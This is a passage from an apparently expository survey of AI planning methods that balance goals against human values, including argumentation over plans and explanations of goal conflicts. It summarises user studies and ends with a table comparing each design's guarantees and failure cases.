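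Since the goal is a hard constraint, the truck drives to the factory even if every route blocks every animal. The method also accounts only for what others can do immediately after the plan, not what they are doing during it. It can protect only what the model represents, so if no fact records whether a vase is broken, breaking it doesn't count as a side effect.

### Leaving the trade-off to people

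In all of these designs, someone must decide in advance how the goal and the values compare. Other methods set out the reasons for and against each plan, or help people discover what they would have to give up.

#### Arguments for and against plans

In *Value-Based Practical Reasoning* (2022), Luo, Liao and Gabbay turn the effects of plans on values into arguments. Their method considers only plans that achieve the goal. An action that promotes a value gives an argument for the plan that contains it, and an action that demotes a value gives an argument against that plan. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument rests on a less important value than the argument it attacks.

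Their example is a robot going to a pharmacy to buy medicine. Its values, from most to least important, are safety, staying in good condition and the neighbour's privacy. It has three routes:

| Route | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| through the neighbour's garden | none | privacy |
| along the path, crossing the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| along the path, using the crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

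The safety argument for the third route defeats the objection about getting wet and is itself undefeated. The safety objection to the second route defeats the only argument for that route. The method therefore recommends the third route, and a person can see why from these arguments.

Every plan that Luo and colleagues' method recommends achieves the goal, and the arguments it accepts together never support two different plans. But the method may recommend no plan. If somebody closes the crosswalk, the safety argument still defeats the argument for the second route, and no argument supports going through the garden, so the robot stays at home. The method never recommends a plan that promotes no value, even if the plan harms nothing. Luo and colleagues could avoid this by counting achievement of the goal as an argument for a plan.

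#### Explaining which goals conflict

People may not know how much they want something until they learn what they would have to give up for it. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* has the user select some soft goals, which a planner treats as hard when it looks for a plan. The user can then ask why the plan doesn't satisfy some other goal, and get an answer such as "because then you couldn't take your child to the music lesson".

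The answers come from *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*. No plan can achieve all the goals in such a set, but removing any one goal makes the rest achievable together. Suppose A, B and C form such a set. If the current plan achieves A and B, the answer to "why not C?" is that the user would have to give up A or B. If the user selects all three, the tool can show that set as the reason there is no plan.

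*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* includes a delivery example with two trucks, little fuel and 11 desired properties. The example has ten minimal conflicts, five of which involve only two properties. In a pilot study on this example, three planning researchers who could ask questions each reached 9 points, and three who couldn't averaged 7.3. One of the three who couldn't ask questions gave up early, and the other two averaged 8.5.

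A larger study followed in 2022. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, recruited people online and compared 50 who could ask questions with 50 who couldn't in each of three domains. Many took part in more than one domain, always in the same group. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to find a plan with as many points as possible, for £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50:

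| Domain | Desired properties | Minimal conflicts | p-value for mean score after 9, 18 and 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon (driving family members to activities) | 13 | 25 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Transport (delivering packages with limited fuel) | 15 | 37 | 0.46, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Rovers (collecting and sending data on Mars) | 14 | 102 | 0.16, 0.65, 0.88 |

In all three domains, the group with explanations had a higher average score throughout, but the difference in Rovers could easily be due to chance. Rovers had far more conflicts, and experience with the tool mattered more there. Participants gave the explanations an average rating of 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

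The comparison may favour the explanations, because Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did. Those who remained may have been more engaged than the other group to begin with. The researchers also assigned the points that participants worked towards, and an ordinary planner could have maximised these without their help. They chose this task because participants had no stake in the outcome, so the results show that participants made better use of the conflicts, not that they made better decisions about what to want.

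The planner does not use the points. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports on an earlier round with 40 people per domain and explains that the intended users have no fixed scores to give the planner. It only has to achieve the goals that the user selects, so it keeps the classical guarantees for those goals. The drawback is that the tool has to compute all the minimal conflicts beforehand, and there can be exponentially many.

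The explanations also don't show why goals conflict. Some participants asked instead about the model's rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it guarantees | Price | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard goal, values rank successful plans | the goal, whenever a plan exists | optimising | the only route is dangerous |
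| Values as hard constraints | the goal and all the values, or a correct report that no plan has both | minor rules can block every plan | the values conflict with each other |
| Protected values above the goal | the goal, if some plan achieves it and keeps every protected value | optimising, and failure is easy to miss | a protected value is already broken |
| Threshold on the score | a score at or above the threshold, if any plan reaches it | someone has to choose the threshold | doing nothing scores well enough |
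| Aspiration | an average result in the stated range, if achievable | finding which averages are achievable | extreme results that average out |
| Test on a finished plan | the goal and a permissible plan, if the plan passes | up to PSPACE-complete | the planner never proposes a permissible plan |
| Fewest side effects | the goal, with as few counted side effects as possible | much longer planning times | the model leaves out the harm |
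| Arguments over plans | the goal, if the method recommends a plan | labelling actions with the values they affect | a harmless plan promotes no value |
| Explanations of conflicts | the goals the user selects, or the smallest conflicts among them | computing every conflict, and the user's time | there are too many conflicts to take in |
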